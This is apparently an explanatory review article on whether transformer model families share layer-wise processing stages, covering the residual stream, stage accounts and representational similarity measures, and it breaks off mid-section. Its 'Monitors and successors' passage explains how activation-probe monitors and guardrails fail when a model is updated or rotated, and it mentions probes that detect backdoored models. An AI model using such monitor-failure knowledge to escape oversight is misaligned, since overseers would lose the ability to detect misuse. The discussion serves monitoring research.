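# Evidence For and Against Shared Processing Stages Across Transformer Families

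## What would it mean for two transformers to share processing stages?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of layers of the same design. Developers train them to predict the next piece of a text. Models that share a developer, a design and a training recipe form a model family, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. The families differ in size, training data and the numbers they compute internally, yet several research groups have reported that their layers do similar work in a similar order. A processing stage is a run of consecutive layers that does one recognisable kind of work. Whether unrelated models share such stages affects how far findings about one model apply to others, and whether a tool that reads one model's internal state could work on another. But "sharing stages" has more than one meaning,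 and each needs its own evidence.

### The path of one token

Suppose a transformer receives the prompt "The capital of France is". A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chat models, the computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. The rest of this example follows the last token, "is".

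The model looks the token up in an embedding table, which returns a vector: a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. This vector then passes through the layers, each of which has two parts. The attention block weighs up the earlier tokens and brings information across from them, which is how anything about "France" reaches the position of "is". The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network in its own right) then works on the vector at this one position. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer *n* the vector is

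*h*ₙ = *e* + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + (*a*₂ + *m*₂) + … + (*a*ₙ + *m*ₙ),

where *e* is the embedding and *a* and *m* are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every block takes its input from it and adds its output back to it, both times through a linear map. The activation, or hidden state, of a token at a given layer is the value of the sum at that point.

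After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A good model gives "Paris" a high probability. Training alone determines what each layer contributes, because the design doesn't assign a job to any particular layer. Agreement between separately trained models would therefore be a real finding.

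### Why layer 14 does not line up with layer 14

For several reasons, we can't test whether two transformers share processing stages by feeding them the same text and comparing their activations number by number.

Transformers differ in the length of their activation vectors. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used models whose activations hold 3,584, 4,096 and 5,120 numbers, and two of those widths occur within the Qwen2.5 family. Transformers also differ in their number of layers. Layer 14 is almost halfway up a model with 32 layers but less than a third of the way up one with 48. Researchers therefore compare layers by relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the model's total. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used layer 14 of 32 in a Llama and a Qwen model and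 layer 21 of 48 in a Gemma model, all at a relative depth of about 0.44. This convention assumes part of what is in question, that two models spread their work over their layers in the same proportions.

Tokenizers also differ between models. The same sentence may be nine tokens in one model and eleven in another, so the fifth token covers different text in each. Studies commonly avoid this problem by using the activation at the last token of the whole input.

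The remaining reason is that the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, and it would apply even to two models with the same width, depth and tokenizer. This affects probes, which are simple classifiers, usually linear, that read a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant offset. Suppose that model A has a residual stream of only two numbers, and that a probe for harmful requests has the weights (1, 0), so it reads only the first number. Model B does the same computation, but with every activation rotated by a quarter turn, so (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*).

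| Request | Activation in A | Probe's score in A | Activation in B | Same probe's score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| Harmful, second | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Harmless, first | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 |
| Harmless, second | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 |

The rotation preserves every distance between requests, and a new probe with the weights (0, 1) would separate the two classes in B perfectly. But the old probe no longer works. The usual measure of how well a probe separates two classes is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The old probe's AUROC is 1 in A but 0.5 in B, which is no better than guessing. After a half turn instead of a quarter turn, it would be 0, because the probe would score every harmful request below every harmless one.

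B can behave like A even though its activations have been rotated, because the next block's weights can reverse the rotation. Let *h* be the activation as a row vector, *Q* the rotation matrix, and *W* the next block's input weights. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that (*hQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*) = *hW*, since a rotation followed by its reverse cancels out. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) states as a theorem that a transformer rotated throughout gives exactly the same outputs for every input, provided the rotation also accounts for the normalisation step, which rescales the vector between the residual stream and the block. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a small trained model whose normalisation treats all directions alike. They multiplied a random rotation into every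 matrix that touches the residual stream. The model's loss, initially about 3.02, rose by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random starts.

The same experiments also found that a few coordinates in large transformers carry values up to twenty times larger than the rest, which would not be expected if coordinates were arbitrary in every respect. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out normalisation and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributed the large values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise describes a residual stream with no preferred rotation before training and some special axes after it. Training therefore does make particular coordinates special, but a few outsized axes do not determine the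 direction in which a model encodes harmfulness, which is the direction a probe needs.

This problem gets worse with more dimensions. A random rotation in two dimensions often leaves a direction fairly close to where it was, but in 4,096 dimensions it almost never does. The typical cosine between a direction and its rotated copy is then about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so the two are nearly perpendicular. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found this effect in nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model, trained from different random starts. McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as combinations of learned features, on one copy and applied it to another. It reconstructed the second copy's activations worse than predicting their average every time would have. Applying a single rotation, estimated from one batch of text, made the reconstruction almost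 as good as on the original copy, and the fitted rotations looked statistically like random ones. These models are very small and differ only in their random start. Between families, where even the widths differ, no pure rotation can map one model's activations onto another's, and experiments are needed to determine whether some other simple map can.

### Monitors and successors

A monitor is a probe with a decision threshold, used to flag a model's inputs or behaviour. If we add 3 to every score in the column for model A, the harmful requests score 5 and the harmless ones 1. The AUROC is still 1 because the ranking has not changed, but a monitor with its threshold at 0 now flags everything. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) makes the same point about real guardrails. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a good AUROC on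 a new model does not show that the old monitor still works there.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google already uses such probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes require little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. But Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that a new model may require new labelled examples, another choice of layer and another round of validation. A monitor that carried over to the new model would save much of that work.

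The new model is often a successor that replaces an earlier model. The developer may make it by training the old weights further, in which case its coordinates start out the same as the old model's and drift from there. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) similarly defines an update as a change of weights or numerical precision that keeps the architecture and the tokenizer, so that layer 14 of the new model still corresponds to layer 14 of the old. Not every release fits this definition. One of the updates that Shire and Kim examined enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 32,768. The developer may instead train the successor from random weights. Whatever the release is called, there is then no more reason to expect it to share its predecessor's coordinates than there was to expect McCann's nine copies to share one another's.

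A model's family name may not show which weights it was trained from. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by further training the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different company. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B share a developer and a recipe, but their activations differ in size, with 2,048 and 5,120 numbers. Tsatsos cites earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on deliberately backdoored models, in which directions that revealed the backdoor carried over between models with the same base model but not between models with different ones.

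### Four claims

Discussions of shared processing tend to run together four claims, which are easier to keep apart if each has a name.

- Same order: the same kinds of work occur in the same order as a token moves up through the layers.
- Same neighbours: inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other, at matching depths.
- Usable activations: one model's later layers can carry on from the other's activations, usually through a small fitted map. Joining two models in this way is called stitching.
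- Portable readout: a probe fitted on one model works on the other.

It is tempting to read the list as a ladder on which each rung supports the next. None of the steps is safe.

Two models could do the same kinds of work in the same order and still represent their inputs quite differently at every stage. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar activations, and that seemingly similar activations can lead to different outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed analytically that either kind of similarity can occur without the other in two-layer linear networks. They also found that requiring a network to withstand noise in its weights greatly narrows the internal representations it can use, which may be one reason real models are more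 alike than they strictly have to be. Their analysis concerns the function of a whole network, though, and a single stage inside a large network is less clearly defined.

Two models can share nearest neighbours without either being able to use the other's activations. Neighbour comparisons measure only how well the relations within one model match those within the other. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University called this "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). The rotation in the table above would not change the result of such a comparison, but model A's next block, with its weights fixed, would go wrong on model B's activations. A fitted map could undo the rotation, but it could not supply what the comparison had missed. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*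 (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) gives an example in which layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours of a news text, out of 2,047 candidates. Many of those neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. It is striking that models from two companies both picked up this trait, but that is not evidence that they match on anything subtler.

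Similarity scores generally call for caution because some features can affect them much more than others. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs by two independent features, one easy and one hard. The task required both, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the activations. A similarity score computed from such activations mostly reflects the easy feature, whereas a monitor may well need to detect a hard one.

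Stitching tests something closer to function, because the second model has to produce good output, but the result also depends on the fitted map. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that a map trained only to get the output right can succeed by feeding the later layers activations unlike any they normally receive, and that this test can rate a layer as more similar to another layer than to itself. In image networks, *Model Stitching* (2023) found that stitching also worked when the receiving layer was at an earlier relative depth than the sending layer, so a working stitch does not show that the two layers are at the same stage. It also does not show that stitching would work in the other direction. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), two representations count as functionally similar only if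 a good map exists in each direction, since one layer may have discarded information that no map can restore.

A portable readout requires less agreement than any of this, but the agreement must be more specific. As Tsatsos observes, a linear probe responds only to the component of an activation along its own weights, so two models could differ in every perpendicular direction without affecting the probe's output. Conversely, a stitch may preserve everything the later layers need to predict text and still distort the direction that a monitor reads. Bakker and Louizos also found cases in which a transferred probe failed even though a probe fitted on the target model could read the property well, so the presence of the property in both models is not enough. Their successful transfers provide little evidence about shared stages, because their main method describes each input by its angles to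 a fixed set of example inputs, computed from the activations of all layers at once. The method can therefore work even if no single layer of the first model has a counterpart in the second.

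## Do different models go through the same stages in the same order?

The idea that layers work in a fixed order became prominent with BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that uses the text on both sides of a token. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, fitted probes to its layers. Parts of speech tended to become readable first, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Engineers had long built language software as a chain of separate programs in much the same order. But *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examined the evidence and found no conclusive support for such a clean separation by layer. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, so later researchers altered the layers and measured what happened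 to the output.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) either deleted a layer by setting its update to zero, which left the residual stream unaltered, or swapped two neighbouring layers by running the later one first. They did this at every depth in four GPT-2 models, from OpenAI's 2019 family, and four Pythia models, and compared the results with those of the intact models. Their measures included the share of tokens for which the top prediction stayed the same and the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

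The altered models kept 72–95% of their original top-prediction accuracy without retraining. The damage depended heavily on depth. Deleting or moving the first layer severely damaged every model, leaving the output probabilities scattered over much of the vocabulary. In the middle of the stack, deleting a layer or swapping two had little effect, and swapping did less harm than deleting.

Much of this follows from the arithmetic of the residual stream. Suppose that an activation *h* enters two layers, which add the updates *f* and *g*. The normal order and the swapped order give

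*h* + *f*(*h*) + *g*(*h* + *f*(*h*)) and *h* + *g*(*h*) + *f*(*h* + *g*(*h*)).

If both updates are small compared with *h*, and neither layer is very sensitive to small changes in its input, then both expressions are close to *h* + *f*(*h*) + *g*(*h*). Deleting the first layer leaves *h* + *g*(*h*), which lacks *f*(*h*). Swapping layers in a stack of small updates should therefore do little damage, and less than deleting them, whether or not the layers fall into stages. Lad and colleagues also attribute the robustness partly to the residual design. The loss of robustness at the ends of the stack needs a further explanation.

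Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of some Pythia models, whereas the GPT-2 models largely kept theirs. This might be because Pythia runs a layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel and GPT-2 runs them in sequence, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's updates in five of seven major open-source models. A layer that partly undoes its neighbour's work is not contributing independently, and models differ in whether their layers do this.

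The percentages for single tokens make the middle layers look more dispensable than they are. If each token had an independent 5% chance of changing, a 100-token answer would stay unchanged less than 1% of the time. Many of these changes would be harmless in ordinary prose, but a single one can spoil a calculation. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested mathematical and symbolic reasoning in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* and found that removing selected components from the middle layers reduced accuracy substantially more than removing components from other layers or at random.

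### Four stages

Lad and colleagues took the uneven damage as a hint that layers at different depths do different work. They looked for more evidence in 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Microsoft Phi families, and proposed four stages.

| Stage | Rough position | Work | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Joins token fragments into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens; severe damage from deletion |
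| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Builds features of meaning from the context | Probes improve while the next-token prediction hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | Midpoint to about 85–90% | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear; the output distribution narrows |
| Residual sharpening | Last tenth or so | Removes unlikely candidates | Suppression neurons take over; MLP updates grow |

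Detokenization reverses some of the tokenizer's work. A tokenizer may cut "refurbishments" into four fragments, none of which means much alone. Lad and colleagues added up the attention that each token pays to the five tokens before it, and found that it was highest in the early layers. They also found an attention head, one of the units in an attention block that each weight the earlier tokens separately, that carries information from the earlier fragments of a word to its last one. This head is in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B, and it behaves differently on random tokens that don't form a word. The first layer seems to act as an extension of the embedding table. That would explain why removing it does so much damage, because every later layer then receives input unlike any it received in training.

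The evidence for feature engineering comes from comparing two measurements. The first is the accuracy of a word-sense probe, which has to tell whether a word such as "bank" means the same thing in two sentences. Its accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. The second is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's unembedding matrix to the activation after an intermediate layer, as though that layer were the last. For "The capital of France is", it would show how probable "Paris" is after each layer. In the first half of the models' layers, the lens spread probability widely across tokens, so features of meaning were present well before any confident prediction.

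However, the logit lens can detect an answer only in the coordinates that the last layer uses, so it may miss the same answer in an earlier layer that uses different ones. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, found this in transformers that make predictions from tables. When they trained a separate decoder for each layer, these decoders performed well from early layers on, while the model's original decoder improved only in later layers. If language models behave similarly, the change near the midpoint may partly reflect a conversion into the last layer's coordinates, and the model may have computed its answer earlier.

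Another sign of prediction ensembling comes from the neurons' weights rather than the lens's reading of the activations. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and hardly changes the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few. Across the 16 models, prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint and become densest at roughly 85% of the depth, after which suppression neurons outnumber them. The density of these neurons varies between models far more than the order in which they appear. In the strongest Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, which is five to eight times the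 density in GPT-2.

"Ensembling" means neurons working in combination. Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to tell whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. The test covered one suffix in one model, so it illustrates the idea more than it establishes a stage.

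To test residual sharpening, they ran some layers twice. Repeating five-layer blocks from the second half of a model narrowed its output distribution, as expected if those layers narrow it in normal use. Joshi (2025) found a related effect in several open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the upper layers, confidence kept changing after the choice of answer had settled. Confidence can need adjusting in either direction, so "sharpening" may be too narrow a name. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the NeurIPS conference, renames the stage residual calibration. It also calls the whole scheme a hypothesis, whereas the earlier abstract called it a framework.

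No single measurement changes at every stage boundary. Attention patterns change at one boundary, probe and lens results at another, and neuron counts at a third. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate, and note that one layer may carry out several stages and that individual tokens may follow their own paths. An average over a million tokens can therefore show an orderly progression even if few of those tokens follow it exactly.

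### Three stages

A rival division of the layers is based on the special marker that many models place before the first word of a text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tracked the length of this marker's activation vector through the layers of models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In most of them, it suddenly grows by a factor of a thousand or more in the first few layers, and the other tokens catch up only near the end. The paper divides the layers into stages at these two points.

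- Mixing, up to about 20% of the depth: tokens spread their attention widely and gather context.
- Compression, from about 20% to 85%: many heads direct most of their attention to the marker, which passes on almost nothing, so the exchange between tokens nearly stops. Heads that do this have formed an attention sink.
- Refinement, the last 15%: the activations of ordinary tokens grow, and many heads attend to a specific position, such as the token itself or the one before it.

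They detect the end of mixing with a mixing score. For each token *i*, the attention weights *a*ᵢⱼ over itself and the earlier tokens add up to one, and their entropy is

*H*ᵢ = −Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ log *a*ᵢⱼ.

The entropy is zero if all the attention goes to one token, and highest if the attention is spread evenly. The mixing score is this entropy averaged over all tokens. In the models studied, the score stays above 0.7 in the early layers and drops to between 0.3 and 0.4 when the marker's activation grows.

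Compression is measured in a similar way. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stack the activations of all tokens in a text as the rows of a matrix and compute each main direction's share of the total squared length. If one direction has nearly all of it, the entropy of the shares is low and the matrix counts as compressed. They prove that a single huge activation is enough to cause compression. If *M* is the squared length of the marker's activation and *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the largest share is at least *M*/(*M* + *R*). In a text of 1,000 tokens whose marker is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, *M*/*R* is 1,000,000/999, so the largest share is at least 0.999.

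This bound holds regardless of the other 999 tokens. Even if they differed from one another as much as ever, the matrix would still count as compressed, so low entropy alone doesn't show that the middle layers condense the meaning of a text. Two other results are better evidence that the content changes. Probes classify texts best at 25–75% of the depth, and on 32 tasks that use a model's activations to compare or sort texts, the middle layers beat the early and late ones by 10–20%. But the compression may not cause these peaks, even though they occur at the same depth.

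In Llama 3 8B, the marker causes both the entropy collapse and the attention sinks. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP update at the marker only, its activation stayed within twice the length of the others, and both effects disappeared. In some other models, sinks persisted even without the compression. The timing seems to depend more on the model than on the text, since the growth begins at layer 5 for every input in Pythia 410M. In the Pythia models they followed through training, the pattern was present by about step 1,000 of 143,000.

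The three stages also appeared in Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT OSS 120B, although the check on these large models used a single prompt. GPT OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many MLPs in a layer, so this design does not rule out the pattern. In its 20-billion-parameter version, the sinks rise and fall from one layer to the next, probably because layers with full attention alternate with layers that attend only to nearby text. Gemma 7B reaches the same result differently, because its marker is large from the start and the early layers shrink the other tokens. State-space models such as Mamba are harder to compare. They replace attention with a running summary of the text, so a score computed from attention weights doesn't apply to them directly, and a hybrid model would have such weights only in some of its layers.

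In both accounts, context comes together early, meaning is easiest to read in the middle, and something changes at about 85% of the depth. Lad and colleagues have prediction begin at the midpoint, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues draw no boundary there, but this difference is mostly a matter of definition. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that answers to multiple-choice questions, read through the logit lens, start to improve at 40–60% of the depth. They drew no boundary there because the marker's activation neither appears nor disappears at that point.

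The two accounts disagree more seriously about attention. In the four-stage account, attention is local at first and becomes less so with depth, while in the three-stage account it is broad at first and often local at the end. Part of the conflict may come from how attention is measured. Attention sinks, where heads attend to a marker at the start of the text, count as distant attention and so lower the local share. Averaging over all heads can also hide a few sharply focused ones. But the model families also differ. Sharp local attention in the last layers is typical of models that use rotary position encoding (RoPE) to encode word order, as most recent models do, while models without it return to broader mixing. Two families can therefore both have a refinement stage even though their attention patterns in that stage are nearly opposite.

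### Looped models and models for tables

Unusual transformers help show which features the stages depend on and which merely tend to accompany them. A looped model runs a block of layers several times, with the same weights, before it produces a token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined four such models, using a mixing score rescaled by the largest entropy possible at each position.

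In Ouro, a model trained as a loop from the start, each pass through the block has a mixing profile much like that of an entire Llama model. Parcae, another looped model, resembles a control of the same design trained with a single pass. So the order of stages can arise within one pass and then repeat. In Ouro, logit lens predictions of the answer become more accurate towards the end of a pass, less accurate as the next one begins, and then more accurate again. The early layers of the block evidently convert the activation from a form suited to output back into one suited to further processing. When developers converted an ordinary Llama model into a looped one, the first and last stages stayed in the layers before and after the loop, and the loop repeated the middle stages.

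Huginn-0125 is the exception, as Blayney and colleagues know of no ordinary model with a similar mixing profile. They attribute this to the model normalising the residual stream at every layer, which stops any activation from becoming enormous. If that marker can't grow, none of the three stages should be expected at the usual places. More generally, the looped models show no consistent compression, yet probes on their activations still tend to do best in the middle layers. Meaning can therefore be readable in the middle layers without a compressed matrix, even though the two coincide in many ordinary models.

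Changes to attention may also alter which stages a model goes through. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer, which does mix, compress and refine, with variants that include gated attention, where the input controls how much each part of the attention output counts. The paper suggests that these gates filter out irrelevant context at every layer, and so may reduce or remove the need for a separate compression stage. If so, the long middle stage of the three-stage account is one way to handle irrelevant context, and developers can build in another.

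Tabular models differ even more from language models. They receive a table in which some rows have labels and predict the labels of the others. They process the rows as an unordered set and learn mainly from synthetic tables. Balef and colleagues tested six of them on 49 classification tasks. In the larger models, layers formed blocks with similar activations. Skipping an early layer usually reduced performance the most, except in TabICL and LimiX-2M, which process the table more thoroughly before the main stack. It makes sense that their first layers matter less if first layers usually convert raw input into a form that later layers can use.

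The rest of the sequence matches less well. Balef and colleagues had to rename three of the four stages, and only two of the six models had a clear prediction-ensembling stage. Removing the last layer did less harm than in language models. The tabular models were also much more sensitive to layer swaps, even though they too have residual streams, so residual connections make a model more likely to tolerate swaps but do not guarantee it. The layers' updates must also be small and compatible enough, which depends on what the model has learned and on the rest of its design.

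In a final experiment from the same work, a small tabular model with a single layer run up to six times performed almost as well as one with six different layers, while a single layer run once did clearly worse. The prediction could improve step by step even though every step used the same weights. Gradual progress through depth is therefore weak evidence that each layer has its own job, at least on tasks like these.

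### How much does the architecture explain?

A decoder-only model starts with the current token and must end with scores for the next token. Some layers must first bring in the context, and the last layers must produce an activation that the unembedding matrix can use. Two models that did this by unrelated methods would still look alike in their first and last layers. Finding an input stage and an output stage in many families is therefore a modest result, even when the measurements are sound.

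But the architecture doesn't fix how the work is divided between the two ends. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained small GPT-2-style transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which splits into two or three others. There are three rounds of splitting in all, and the symbols from the last round are the tokens. The model is given every token except the last, which it has to predict. Because a symbol can split into two or three, a short run of tokens often has several possible structures.

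The best method for such sentences is the inside-outside algorithm, which first works up from the tokens to the phrases they might form, then uses the surrounding phrases to rule out the wrong ones. In models with 6 and 12 layers, Parley found a similar division after training. Probes could read the most abstract hidden symbol from about the middle of the stack, and the second half then gradually improved the prediction. Early in training, the models relied on the last few tokens, and only the first few layers contributed.

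The division into two halves did not appear when every symbol split into three, which kept the structure fixed. In a three-layer model, each layer used one more level of the grammar, and the prediction improved from the first layer on. Both sets of models had to turn tokens into a prediction, so that requirement alone cannot produce the two halves. A likely cause is the ambiguity of the varied sentences, which a model can resolve only by using more of the context. The comparison is imperfect because the models that showed two halves had more layers, and three-layer models never fully learned the varied grammar. Still, it makes the data a plausible part of the explanation, since developers in different companies train on similar human text, which is full of such ambiguities.

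Agreement between models is more informative in the middle layers, because neither the tokenizer nor the unembedding matrix determines what they contain. Zhang and colleagues tested what Qwen3 represents there, using patterns such as ABBA, which can appear as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another with no words in common. They trained probes on one vocabulary to recognise the pattern from each layer's updates, then tested the probes on the other. The probes transferred best in the middle layers, at about the depth where it became harder to read which words were present. Those layers had replaced some information about particular words with information about the relation between them.

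Zhang and colleagues also ranked attention heads by a statistical measure of whether a head mainly combines information with other heads or preserves existing information. In Qwen3-8B, the combining heads cluster in the middle layers. When they removed heads from Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell most without the combining heads, moderately when heads were removed at random, and least without the preserving heads. The exact profile across depth is less certain, because including only the MLP blocks gives a gradual transition, while including attention as well gives a distinct peak.

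These results support a shared order in the middle layers as well as at the two ends of the stack. However, the pattern test compares two vocabularies within one model, so it does not show whether Qwen and Gemma organise those relations in the same way.

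## How is the similarity of two models' layers measured?

Comparing the middle layers of Qwen and Gemma directly means comparing activations that differ in both width and coordinates. Researchers run the same inputs through both models and reduce the two sets of activations to one similarity score. Klabunde and colleagues set a strict standard for such scores. A score should stay the same under any change that leaves the two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand, and it should change under any other. Rotating the residual stream is an obvious example of a change that should not affect the score. The common measures differ in which other changes affect them, so they can give opposite results for the same two layers.

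### Five measures

Suppose *n* inputs pass through both models. Let *X* be the table of activations at one layer of the first model, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate, and let *Y* be the same for a layer of the second. Corresponding rows of *X* and *Y* come from the same input, but the two tables may have different numbers of columns. Most measures first subtract each column's mean, so that adding a constant vector to every activation in a layer doesn't change the result. Below, ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*.

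Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers cannot match the neurons of two brains one to one. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a brain region or a model by the distances between its responses to every pair of stimuli. With *n* inputs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such distances. RSA lists them in the same order for both models, replaces each distance by its rank, and correlates the ranks:

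RSA = corr(rank(*d*ₓ), rank(*d*ᵧ)).

The score is 1 if both models put all pairs in the same order, from most to least alike. With straight-line distance, rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling a model's activations doesn't change the score, nor does any other distortion that preserves the order of the distances. Many studies instead define distance as one minus the correlation between two activation vectors. A rotation can then change the score, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

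SVCCA, short for singular vector canonical correlation analysis, has two steps. A singular value decomposition first finds the directions along which each model's activations vary most, and keeps enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 99%. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then looks for one direction in each model such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats the search for further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If it finds *r* pairs with correlations *ρ*₁ to *ρ*ᵣ, the score is their mean:

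SVCCA = (*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + … + *ρ*ᵣ)/*r*.

CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear map, even one that stretches one direction a thousandfold and shrinks another. SVCCA does so only if the map doesn't change which directions its first step keeps. Rotations and uniform scaling never change which directions are kept.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that such tolerance goes too far. They proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score, because such a map can move any *n* linearly independent points onto any other *n*. In a study with 1,024 inputs and activations of 4,096 numbers, CCA without the first step would therefore be useless.

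Their alternative was linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

An equivalent way to calculate CKA is to list, for each model, the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs, including each input paired with itself, and then take the cosine between the two lists. The result ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling the activations doesn't change it, but stretching some directions more than others does. Directions along which the activations vary widely count for much more than the rest.

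Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts, then used each similarity measure to match every layer to its counterpart in the other copies. They matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, compared with 9.9% and 15.1% with two versions of SVCCA. This result was a major reason CKA became the standard measure. The measures differed less in small transformers, where all of them beat chance.

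Orthogonal Procrustes distance asks how close a rotation or reflection *Q* can bring one table to the other:

*d*² = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖², over all *Q* with *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*.

If the widths differ, columns of zeros can pad the narrower table. Multiplying out gives ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 tr(*Q*ᵀ*Y*ᵀ*X*), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, so only the last term depends on *Q*. The singular value decomposition factors *Y*ᵀ*X* into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, in which *U* and *V* are rotations or reflections and Σ has the singular values *σ*₁, *σ*₂, … on its diagonal. The best choice is *Q* = *UV*ᵀ, which makes the trace equal to the sum of the singular values. The solution is therefore

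*d*² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + …).

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) first centre both tables and scale each to a total length of 1, so that *d*² ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 2. The distance is then unaffected by the same changes as CKA. Computing it also gives an explicit map, *Q*, from one model's coordinates to the other's.

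Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) discards most of this geometry. For each input *i*, let *N*ₓ(*i*) and *N*ᵧ(*i*) be the sets of its *k* nearest other inputs in the two models. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

mKNN = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*.

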